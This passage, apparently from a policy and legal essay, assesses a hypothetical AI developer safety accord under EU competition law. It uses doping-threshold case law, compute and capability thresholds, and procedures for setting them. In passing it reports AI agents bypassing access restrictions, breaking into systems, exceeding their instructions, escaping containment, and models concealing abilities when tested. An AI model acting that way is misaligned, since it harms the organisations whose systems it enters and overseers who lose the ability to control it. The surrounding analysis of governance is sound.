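| Cyberattack | Agents without normal safeguards break into real companies | A criminal turns the same ability on a hospital or power grid | An attack that kills many people or disables a country's essential services |
| Loss of control | Agents exceed their instructions, and developers notice late or fail to stop them promptly | A model passes a serious fault to its successor, where it grows | People permanently lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems |
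| Biological misuse | None with current models in ordinary users' hands | A model helps someone with relevant training to produce a known pathogen | A novice, or someone with a novel pathogen, causes a pandemic |

The evidence is strongest for cyberattack, though it is still uncertain whether a criminal could get past a developer's safeguards to use the dangerous ability, and how well the victim's defences would hold. Loss of control has already occurred in a small and temporary form, but the compounding fault that Rule 3 addresses is only a plausible mechanism. Biological misuse is also only plausible, with less direct evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus, but what university scientists can do in their own laboratory is weak evidence of what a terrorist could do with a subscription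 to an AI model.

### What this evidence could support

Rule 1, on shared tests and incident reports, has the best support. Several developers suffered similar failures within a short period, and two blamed configuration errors in outside testers' exercises. An early warning about the first such error could have led every other developer to check its own tests. Voluntary disclosure was often slow. For example, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's first public statement on Hugging Face came four days before AISI's agents, which had open internet access, began misbehaving. A fuller account might have persuaded AISI to close the connection, though AISI could have seen the need from the headline alone.

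The evidence on cyberattacks supports Rule 2 well. Anthropic calculated that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, which suggests that release safeguards can stop harmful actions. Human attackers who try to evade the filters are a harder test, so the signatories would need results from people paid to break the filters. For biological misuse, the novice trial and the experts' estimates support different conclusions. A court might accept inexpensive safeguards that rarely block legitimate research, but the record would hardly justify keeping a useful model off the market for months.

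The incidents support Rule 3 in one important way, because several involved models that developers were using only internally, which safeguards that begin at release would not have caught. The incidents also provide some evidence that faults take weeks to discover. The first message between OpenAI's agents dates from 12 May and the decisive security alert from 19 July, 68 days later. But OpenAI staff had observed part of the problem after two weeks, so much of the delay came from poor communication inside the company. And the agents revealed the fault by working, so OpenAI would have learned nothing by leaving the model idle for 90 days.

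The developers' own pauses do not support 90 days either. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains, and for 11 days in the autumn. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence that its models behaved well. Anthropic also suspended part of its work, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies acted without a joint rule, although neither was stopping altogether (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026).

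After the September escape, OpenAI went further: it abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run with better alignment. That decision resembles the most useful part of a repaired Rule 3, which would bar a model with an unresolved serious fault from training its successor. The evidence supports such a bar, together with monitored testing, much better than it supports a fixed waiting period.

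None of this evidence supports Rule 4, the refusal to deal with developers who do not sign. The incidents involved some of the largest developers, including two that would be natural signatories. Hugging Face, which would not have been a party to the accord, contained the July intrusion on its own.

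## Where to draw the line: thresholds from doping to AI

Rule 2 of the example accord, on safeguards, and Rule 3, on the 90-day wait, both depend on a numerical capability threshold. If the signatories set it too high, dangerous models escape both rules; if too low, the rules hold back harmless models. The best guide to how a court would review their choice is the European Court of Justice's *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), one of the two cases that the public-interest test is named after. The swimmers in that case challenged a doping limit of 2 nanograms.

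### Two swimmers and a urine test

On 31 January 1999, the professional long-distance swimmers David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen came first and second in a World Cup race at Salvador de Bahia in Brazil. Both tested positive for nandrolone, a banned anabolic steroid. The body can produce small amounts of nandrolone itself, so the accredited laboratories counted a man's sample as positive only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina's sample measured 9.7 nanograms per millilitre and Majcen's 3.9. The international swimming federation suspended them for four years, the minimum for a first offence with an anabolic substance, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the bans.

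In January 2000 experiments showed that a person who had eaten certain foods, such as boar meat, could exceed the limit without taking any drug. The swimmers and the federation took the case back to the arbitrators, who cut the bans to two years in May 2001. A week later the swimmers complained to the Commission, arguing that the limit was a concerted practice between the International Olympic Committee and its 27 laboratories, that it had no scientific basis, and that it could exclude innocent or merely careless athletes. The Commission rejected the complaint. The Court of First Instance then dismissed the swimmers' challenge to that decision, holding that anti-doping rules are purely sporting and fall outside competition law.

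The CJEU rejected that reasoning. Anti-doping rules can restrict competition, because an unjustified penalty can shut an athlete out of sporting events, so the rules must not go beyond what the proper conduct of sport requires. The Court said they could do so in where they draw the line between doping and innocent conduct, or in how severe the penalties are.

On the first point, the Court held that the limit would be unjustified only if it was too low to take enough account of natural production. Across all the studies published at the time, average natural production was 0.1 nanograms, a twentieth of the limit, and the highest observed value was about 1.4 nanograms, nearly a third below the limit. The swimmers pointed out that an expert had warned about boar meat as early as 1993. The Court replied that nobody had shown that most scientists recognised this risk at the relevant time, and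 that studies published after the Commission's decision could not make it unlawful.

The swimmers also never said what the limit should have been. They did not argue that the penalties were excessive, so the Court did not examine them. Advocate General Léger called their notice of appeal "particularly muddled". A better-prepared challenger might have contested the penalties, since the arbitrators had already halved them.

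The result offers developers limited reassurance, because the Court was reviewing a Commission decision and asked only whether the swimmers had shown a manifest error in it. Since Tondela, the party relying on the public-interest test has to prove that its rule is justified. The figures on natural production would probably still be sufficient, but on boar meat the sports bodies would now need convincing evidence that the risk was small. They could not wait for the athletes to prove that most scientists believed the risk was real.

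### What a court would ask of any threshold

The judgment suggests five questions:

1. **Does the measured quantity relate to the harm?** Nobody disputed that nandrolone can improve an athlete's performance.
2. **How far is the line from innocent cases?** The limit was 20 times the natural average and above every natural value on record.
3. **Did the line fit what scientists knew at the time?** The Court mentioned both the date of the rules and the date of the bans, and did not have to choose between them.
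4. **Where else could the line be?** The swimmers lost partly because they had no answer.
5. **What happens to someone who crosses it?** A four-year ban calls for a more accurate line than a warning would. An athlete could at least get a shorter ban by proving that he had not knowingly taken the substance.

AI developers would have trouble answering the first question. A nanogram is the same amount in every sample, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. One extra point on an AI test can mean a large improvement or hardly any. Signatories would therefore have to base every AI threshold on a proxy for what they care about.

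### The AI Act's line at 10^25 operations

The simplest substitute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances.

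A developer can know in advance how much compute it will use to train a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the legislators' explanation that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing power up front. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will.

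The same article lets the developer rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, and the types of input and output. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

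The figure has not changed since the Act came into force. The Commission has to amend it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, dated 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. EU legislators could have revised it that summer, when they passed a package of amendments to the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a ban on sexual deepfakes and several new deadlines, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, confirms that the amendments left the systemic-risk rules unchanged.

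A compute threshold will always include some harmless models. For example, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. (The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).) PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model above this threshold is not general-purpose if it is good only at transcribing speech.

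Errors of this kind are tolerable in the AI Act because a developer can contest them and the consequences are fairly mild. A company whose model is above the 10^25 threshold takes on the duties in Article 55, but it can keep selling the model. If the accord attached a 90-day wait to the same figure, the developer of a harmless model above the line would lose much more. The signatories also could not justify the figure by citing the Act, because the Act presumes only that a model above the line is among the most advanced, not that training a successor would be too dangerous.

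### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence against compute thresholds on 4 December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more ability from the same compute.

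If the signatories had set their threshold at 10^26 operations in January 2026, it would have missed most of that year's Claude models. It might still have caught the most dangerous ones, since, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), "most" is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25 in a little over two years. The signatories could keep lowering the threshold, but then they would catch more and more models whose developers had used the compute for something harmless.

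A compute threshold also raises a competition problem. A company with efficient algorithms can stay below the threshold with a model as capable as a less efficient rival's, while the rival is restricted. Kaplan's figures suggest that Anthropic would have benefited from a threshold of 10^26. He was not asking for one, but a judge would want to know which signatory had proposed the figure and how much compute its own models used.

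In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers.

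Pretraining loss is hard to use as a legal threshold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A limit seven years away at the old rate would be one year away at the new one. Radar Digital adds that measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

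Kaplan's data show how loosely loss and capability can be connected. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One of his concerns, as Radar Digital reports, is that developers would respond by intensifying reinforcement learning, which may create safety risks of its own. In the terms of the public-interest test, the limit could then make its own objective harder to reach.

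A developer could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear less advanced than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be good as part of a larger scheme.

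Rivals that compare their models' losses also learn something commercially valuable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. As with incident reports, signatories that wanted a loss threshold would do better to send the figures to an independent body.

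### How far the companies' capability thresholds agree

The accord's own threshold is supposed to measure dangerous ability directly. Many developers' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, already include such thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, a developer specifies in advance an ability that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological weapons. The developer then tests for that ability, for example in a trial with novices.

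The frameworks list similar abilities as dangerous. All the major ones include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For weapons, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 distinguishes between helping a person with basic training to create a known threat and helping an expert to create a new one. Anthropic's two levels are divided in a similar way.

They agree much less on where each line is. OpenAI measured a novice's improvement against the tools available in 2021, whereas the trial with 153 novices compared AI users with people who had the present-day internet, so the same model could pass one comparison and fail the other. The 2025 frameworks also used different standards for AI research. OpenAI asked whether a model helped its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, Anthropic asked whether it could fully replace an entry-level remote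 researcher, and Google DeepMind asked whether it had substantially accelerated AI progress. OpenAI later estimated how many research tasks its agents complete, but that estimate is not enough to determine which of these standards its models have met.

The EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Each company chooses its own levels, so the code is good authority for having a capability threshold but not for where to set it.

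Developers are also running short of tests that a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) recalls that companies used to cite low scores as proof that a model was below a danger threshold. By early 2026, models scored too well on many of the tests for this to work. The same year, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but described the process behind it as "breaking down". When no test can rule out the danger, a company has to use its judgement. It may do that for its own products, but five competitors who jointly judge which models reach the market will find it hard to show a court where the rule ends and their discretion begins.

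Using one threshold for both Rule 2 and Rule 3 makes this worse. A model might cross the threshold only because it knows a lot about viruses. It would need safeguards before release, but its knowledge of viruses is no reason to keep it from writing training code. Rule 3 would delay its successor for 90 days and do nothing to prevent a loss of control. The signatories would need a separate threshold for Rule 3, based on how much AI research a model does and whether it can evade the people monitoring it. Anthropic's December proposal includes both measures, along with tests of finished models and independent evaluators who have access to the companies' internal processes.

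### Twenty models and one test

An invented example shows the effect of moving the threshold. The signatories plan to release 20 models, 4 of which are dangerous. They run the same test on each model, and a score of 80 or more triggers Rule 2. At that threshold, the test flags 3 of the 4 dangerous models and 2 of the 16 harmless ones. This means 3 of the 5 flagged models are dangerous, and so is 1 of the 15 cleared models.

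Suppose the safeguards take two months to install. The table compares this line with a lower and a higher one.

| Line | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Needless delay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12 months |
| 80 points | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 months |
| 90 points | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |

If a rule misses some dangerous models, that counts mainly against its suitability. A rule that catches three dangerous models out of four can still achieve its aim, so one miss should not make it unsuitable. A miss matters more when the risk is misuse, because a criminal can choose the model that the rule missed.

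Needless flags weaken the case that a threshold is necessary and strictly proportionate, but a challenger cannot simply demand a higher one. A threshold of 90 points restricts competition less than one of 80, but it also protects people less, so it is not an equally effective alternative. Whether catching the fourth dangerous model justifies eight more months of needless delay is a question of strict proportionality, and the answer depends on how bad the harm would be.

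The challenger should argue, as the swimmers never did, that a different line would free harmless models without letting any dangerous one through. If the two wrongly flagged models scored 81 and 82, and all three dangerous models that the test caught scored 85 or more, a line at 83 would protect people just as well without needless delay, so the line at 80 would fail the necessity test.

A second examination may work better than any single line. Suppose the signatories flag every model that scores 70 or more, and independent experts then spend half a month on each of the ten flagged models. The experts confirm all 4 dangerous models and clear 5 of the 6 harmless ones. The cleared models are delayed by two and a half months in total, and the sixth by two months, if its developer installs the safeguards in the meantime. That makes four and a half months of needless delay, instead of twelve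 under a flat line at 70, with no loss of protection. A judge could reasonably reject the flat line on this basis. The AI Act similarly sets a rough line first and allows a chance to rebut it afterwards. But if the experts cleared one of the dangerous models, the second examination would no longer be equally effective, and the signatories could defend the flat line.

Real signatories would know much less than these figures assume. Catching three of four dangerous models is weak evidence that a test is good, because a test that catches dangerous models only half the time would still catch at least three of the four in about 31 per cent of cases. Nobody could be certain which models were dangerous, either. Scientists could find out how much nandrolone the body produces by testing men who had not taken any, but a model that has done no harm might be safe, or might not yet have been used by someone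 who would misuse it.

A test can also become less useful without becoming less accurate. If 12 of the next 20 models are dangerous and the test makes errors at the same rate, it will catch 9 and miss 3. With the same threshold, the signatories would let through three times as many dangerous models as before, which is a reason to plan to revise it.

### Safety margins and measurement error

Engineers leave a margin between the load a bridge is allowed to carry and the load that would break it. An AI threshold needs a similar margin because a test may understate what a model can do. The testers may not have found the best way to use the model, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Users may also find ways to get more out of a model after its release. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin that accounts for such uncertainties.

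The margin in Meca-Medina favoured the athletes subject to the rule. The laboratories set the nandrolone limit above the highest natural value on record to avoid punishing innocent athletes, and accepted that some who had taken small doses would escape. AI developers would instead set their threshold below the point of danger to protect the public, accepting that it would catch some harmless models. The Court's approval of the nandrolone limit therefore does not extend to a precautionary margin of this kind.

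The signatories should be able to explain each part of their margin. Suppose danger begins at 90 points. If repeated tests of the same model typically differ by 4 points, and earlier models gained up to 6 points from better tools in the months after release, the signatories have a good case for a line at 80. If they lowered it by another 10 points just to be careful, they would flag four more harmless models in the example above and have no evidence to defend the extra margin.

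Better measurement can sometimes replace part of the margin. Averaging four runs of a test halves the random error and takes a developer a few days of testing, whereas with a wider margin it might lose months of sales. A court could see the extra runs as a less restrictive alternative. However, they would not reduce a systematic error. If a model fails to show an ability whenever it detects signs of a test, all four runs will miss that ability.

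Measurements of compute are also imprecise. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on how to calculate it, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations, below the Act's line, could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it. Both swimmers' results would still have been over the limit if reduced by 30 per cent, even Majcen's 3.9 nanograms. A court should be much more cautious about a model that scores 81 against a line of 80 than about one that scores 95, and the accord could provide for a second test whenever a result is that close.

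### A line just above the signatories' own models

Suppose the signatories' best models score 79, 78 and 76, and they agree on a safeguard threshold of 80. None of their current models needs new safeguards, but a newcomer whose first model scores 81 has to install them to join, and may not have the money or staff to do so.

A threshold set above the signatories' own models looks bad, but it can have an innocent explanation. A danger threshold is supposed to take effect before models become dangerous, so if the signatories' current models are safe, it should be above them. The code of practice even requires a level that the model has not yet reached. The coincidence alone proves nothing, but it is a reason to look closely at where the figure came from.

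The order of events would be the most useful evidence. If experts linked 80 points to a specific danger before anyone had tested the signatories' models, the narrow gap is probably luck. If the companies saw the scores first and then discussed the line, a judge could infer that they chose it to protect their own sales. The companies would struggle to justify the change if an earlier draft had set the line at 75, which would have caught all three models.

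What the signatories do later matters just as much. Their next models will probably score above 80. If they then install the safeguards, that will show the line constrains them. If they conclude that 80 was too cautious and raise it to 90, they will need new scientific evidence, and better evidence than a newcomer would have needed for the same change. The signatories would therefore be in a stronger position if at least one of their existing products had failed the test on the first day and they had applied the rule to it anyway.

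## Who sets the threshold, and by what procedure

A judge can rarely prove that competitors chose a danger threshold to suit their own models, but can find out who had a chance to object and how the companies dealt with the objections. A careful procedure makes a self-serving choice harder and leaves a record for the court. EU law requires some of these safeguards when a body controls whether its rivals may compete.

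### Organisers that control their rivals

In Greece, anyone who wanted to hold a motorcycle competition needed a public permit, which the authorities could grant only with the consent of the automobile club ELPA. ELPA also organised its own competitions and sold sponsorship and advertising for them. In 2000, MOTOE, another non-profit association, applied to hold a series of races. It got no permit because ELPA had not consented, and it sued the Greek state. In MOTOE (C-49/07, 2008), the CJEU ruled that a state may not give an organiser this power without restrictions, obligations and review. MOTOE did not have to show that ELPA had acted out of self-interest, because the power itself gave ELPA an advantage over its competitors.

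Private bodies sometimes give themselves a similar power. In *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the world federation for figure skating and speed skating, which ran championships and also decided which events other organisers could hold. Skaters who took part in an unauthorised event risked a ban, possibly for life, so a rival organiser would have struggled to find skaters. The federation had no transparent, objective criteria for authorising events. The Court held that the safeguards from MOTOE apply however a body acquired the power.

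FIFA and UEFA had the same two roles in European Superleague, decided on the same day. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) quotes FIFA's statutes, under which no international match or competition may take place without prior permission from football's governing bodies. When a group of leading clubs planned their own league, FIFA and UEFA threatened to exclude the clubs and players that joined. The Court accepted that football may need a system of prior approval, but required it to have proper criteria and procedures.

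In both cases the Court held that an unchecked power of this kind restricts competition by object, so the federations could not rely on the public-interest test. If the body is dominant, the power also infringes Article 102, the treaty's ban on abusing a dominant position. An agreement can therefore fail for lack of a procedure before anyone weighs its benefits.

OTOC (C-1/12, 2013) concerned a professional body that competed with the training providers it approved. Portuguese accountants had to earn an average of 35 training credits a year. Their professional body reserved 12 of these for its own courses and decided which other providers could teach the rest. Its conditions for approval were vague, and providers had to apply at least three months before a course began, so they could not respond quickly to events such as a change in tax law. The Court found that clear, non-discriminatory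 criteria, open to review, would have restricted competition less.

Review must ultimately be by a court. In Seraing (C-600/23, August 2025), FIFA had fined a Belgian club and barred it from registering players because it had sold an investment company a share in its players' economic rights. The Court of Arbitration for Sport largely upheld the penalties, Switzerland's highest court dismissed the club's appeal, and the appeal court in Brussels treated the award as final. The CJEU held that a court in a Member State must be able to examine in depth whether such an award complies with fundamental EU rules, including competition law. That court must also be able to refer questions to the CJEU, which a Swiss court cannot do.

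### What the law requires and what merely helps

| Safeguard | Body that controls rivals' access to the market | Any other joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and precise criteria, available before anyone applies them | Required | Good evidence |
| Equal treatment | Required | Good evidence |
| Objective and proportionate penalties | Required | Required as part of strict proportionality |
| Time limits that do not keep rivals out of the market | Required | Good evidence |
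| Review by a court that can refer questions to the CJEU | Required | The parties cannot contract out of it |
| Written reasons | Required in practice, since a court can hardly review an unexplained decision | Good evidence |
| Independent panel, published evidence, consultation, expiry date | Good evidence | Good evidence |

It is uncertain whether the example accord's association belongs in the middle column. The association sells no models, so its lawyers could deny that it has a conflict of interest. But its members sell models, and they control it. Under Rule 2, a company's rivals would in effect decide whether its next model may go on sale without new safeguards. Each signatory agreed to that, which weakens the comparison with the skaters. If Rule 4 remains, this agreement weakens the comparison much less, because a company that left would lose the other signatories' business, and outsiders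 would be under the same pressure.

Without Rule 4, an outsider can ignore the threshold unless large customers or cloud providers start to insist on the association's approval. The drafters should still assume that the stricter column applies. The extra safeguards would be a small burden, and wrongly assuming that the less strict column applies could turn Rule 2 into a restriction by object.

### The Commission's conditions for standards

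The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on technical standards. An agreement on a standard will normally not restrict competition by effect if four conditions are met:

- anyone affected can take part in setting the standard;
- the procedure for adopting it is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with it;
- everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

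The guidelines limit the Commission's discretion but do not bind courts. An agreement outside them is not presumed unlawful, but the parties have to assess its effects in the ordinary way.

Rule 2 fails the third condition, because a signatory whose model exceeds the threshold must install the safeguards, but it can meet three others. Making the rule optional would bring it within the guidelines but might make it useless against the company most tempted to skip a precaution.

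The guidelines' chapter on sustainability agreements is a closer model. It allows participants to bind themselves as long as they impose no obligations on outsiders and stay free to adopt stricter standards. They may not exchange more sensitive information than the standard requires, and companies that did not take part must be able to adopt the standard later. Either the participants' combined market share must be no more than 20 per cent, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Frontier developers would probably exceed that share, so they would have to show that the safeguards do not make their models much worse for ordinary users. Fitting AI safety into a chapter on sustainability would take some argument, but a judge could use its conditions.

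The condition on access matters if one signatory owns the best filter for dangerous biological questions and the agreed safeguards describe that filter closely, because every other developer would then need a licence from a competitor. The owner should have to promise fair licence terms before the association adopts them, or the association should specify what a filter must achieve and leave the method open.

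### A procedure for Rule 2

The following procedure is invented, like the accord itself, and takes 16 weeks to set a threshold.

1. **Publish the evidence.** In week 0 the association publishes the tests, incidents and expert reviews that it intends to rely on, including unfavourable results. Signatories deposit their own models' scores under seal, and nobody opens them until the threshold is final. This helps to show that the objective is legitimate, because the companies cannot fit the line to their own products.
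2. **Have an independent panel propose the line.** By week 6, experts with no shares in or recent work for any developer propose a threshold and explain how crossing it is linked to a specific harm. That explanation is the core of the case on suitability. They also examine a higher line, a lower line and a second examination of borderline models, which is the comparison the necessity test requires.
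3. **Consult the people affected.** For six weeks anyone may comment, and the panel specifically invites recent entrants, open-weight developers, customers and security researchers. An open-weight developer, for example, might show that removing dangerous material from the training data works as well as monitoring users. This step serves necessity, since outsiders have the strongest reason to point out a milder measure.
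4. **Give written reasons.** By week 16 the panel publishes its decision, the alternatives it rejected and an estimate of what needless delays would cost. The signatories may accept or reject the threshold but may not change the number. The reasons give a judge something to review under strict proportionality.
5. **Apply the line without exposing secrets.** A developer sends its test results and planned release date to the panel's staff, never to other signatories. The staff reply within ten working days. Necessity again supports this step, because an exchange of launch plans between rivals would restrict competition without making anyone safer.
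6. **Allow an appeal.** A developer that disputes a decision can go to different experts, who have 15 working days to decide, and then to a court in a Member State. The appeal serves strict proportionality by shortening needless delays, and the court review meets the requirement in Seraing.
7. **Set review and expiry dates.** The panel reviews the threshold every six months, and it lapses after 18 months unless the association repeats the whole procedure. This keeps the rule suitable as models change, and strictly proportionate because no delay continues by default.

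If agreed safeguards take two months to install, a developer whose harmless model is wrongly flagged would lose those two months under a rule without appeal. With a right of appeal, it would wait at most 25 working days, or five weeks, if it appealed at once and won.

Choosing the panel is the hardest part, because whoever picks the experts can influence the threshold. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter mainly about climate standards, recommends that industry play no part in selecting non-industry representatives. It also asks standards bodies to help participants with few resources and to explain why they did not adopt a suggestion. For AI, the Commission's AI Office and national safety institutes could nominate the panel. The signatories to the joint safety rules would still have to pay for it, preferably by committing the money several years in advance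 so that nobody can withdraw it after an unwelcome decision.

Nobody has a perfect test for dangerous AI, and the requirement that the Skating Union's criteria be precise need not rule out expert judgement. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the example of criteria that promote competitions based on equality of opportunity and merit, and those criteria are not numerical. The panel could announce in advance what evidence it will consider for a borderline model and what a developer must show to have the model cleared, but it could not add a ground for refusal after seeing who had built the model.

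An independent panel would not take the accord outside competition law. In Reiff (1993), the CJEU held that the German boards that fixed road haulage tariffs were not associations of undertakings. Their members were independent experts who had to consider the public interest, and a minister could overrule them. The example accord would also use independent experts, but no minister could overrule them, and the companies would make the final decision on whether to adopt the threshold.

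### The White House accord and the Frontier Model Forum

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord is under 400 words long (AFP, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

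The signatories did not follow anything like the procedure above. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had during a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he then circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign. Neither report mentions that smaller developers were consulted.

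This matters less for competition law than it might seem, because the White House accord restricts very little. Each company designs its own controls, hires its own auditor and can release a model without a rival's permission. The text sets no common threshold for danger. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. He also quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying that developers are "moving together as one". A challenger would repeat that phrase in court, but it proves little while the companies remain free to release what they like.

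The commitments have since become more specific. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission attended the meeting that set these dates, in his role as a vice chair of the government's AI task force. His presence may reassure the companies' American lawyers, but a company that follows a voluntary pledge acts by its own choice, so it is not shielded from Article 101. If the six companies merged their separate minimum standards, they would need much more of the procedure that Rule 2 needs.

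According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told developers in October to report incidents. This part of the American arrangement is better than the accord's because reports to a government body reveal less to competitors than the direct exchange in Rule 1.

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a trade association, and each member company still sets its own thresholds. It began in 2023 with four developers, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members develop common methods for testing and safeguards, publish some of the results, and share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

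| | Procedure for Rule 2 | White House accord | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | An independent panel, after consultation | Meta's chief executive, with help from Nvidia and officials | Members and the Forum's staff |
| Who decides whether a model is too dangerous | The panel | Each company | Each company |
| Consequence for a developer | No release without the agreed safeguards | No penalty | No binding common rule |
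| Challenge | Appeal, then a court | No appeal, but little to appeal against | Little to appeal against |
| End date | 18 months | None announced | Not applicable |

The Forum would be a good place to prepare the evidence for step 1, since its members have most of the data. But it would be a poor choice to set the threshold, because only frontier developers can join, and they would benefit if the threshold created a high barrier to entry.

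### A fair procedure for an unnecessary rule

Following this procedure does not make a rule necessary. If a wait that ends when the tests are complete protects people as well as a fixed 90-day wait, a challenger can rightly argue that the fixed period is unnecessary, however much the signatories consulted. The consultation record may even help the challenger. If a start-up's submission described a cheaper safeguard and the signatories ignored it, that submission becomes damaging evidence against them.

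Procedure matters more when a judge cannot settle the science. In Technische Universität München (1991), a German university imported an electron microscope from Japan and asked for an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts, who thought a European microscope could do the same work. The CJEU annulled the decision without comparing the microscopes itself. It found that the experts lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, the university had no chance to explain its needs, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. The Court said these procedural guarantees are all the more important when an authority has discretion over a technical question.

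Private companies cannot claim the Commission's discretion, so courts would defer to them less than to an authority that followed an equally good procedure. A bad procedure could still hurt their case as much as it would hurt an authority's, because a judge who learns that the panel included no biologist, or that the companies rewrote its conclusions, has reason to doubt the biological evidence whatever its merits.

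Some of the companies' critics would also rather have talks under a better procedure than no talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but propose a structure for holding safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

### When 16 weeks is too long

A procedure that satisfies a court may be too slow to protect anyone. On METR's figures, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would double in roughly the time the panel needs to set one threshold. A test that was difficult in week 0 could be easy by week 16. The panel can limit this problem by defining the danger in words, such as "substantial help to a novice who wants to make a known pathogen". It can then replace an outdated test without restarting the whole procedure, though it would have to publish the new test before using it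 on any model.

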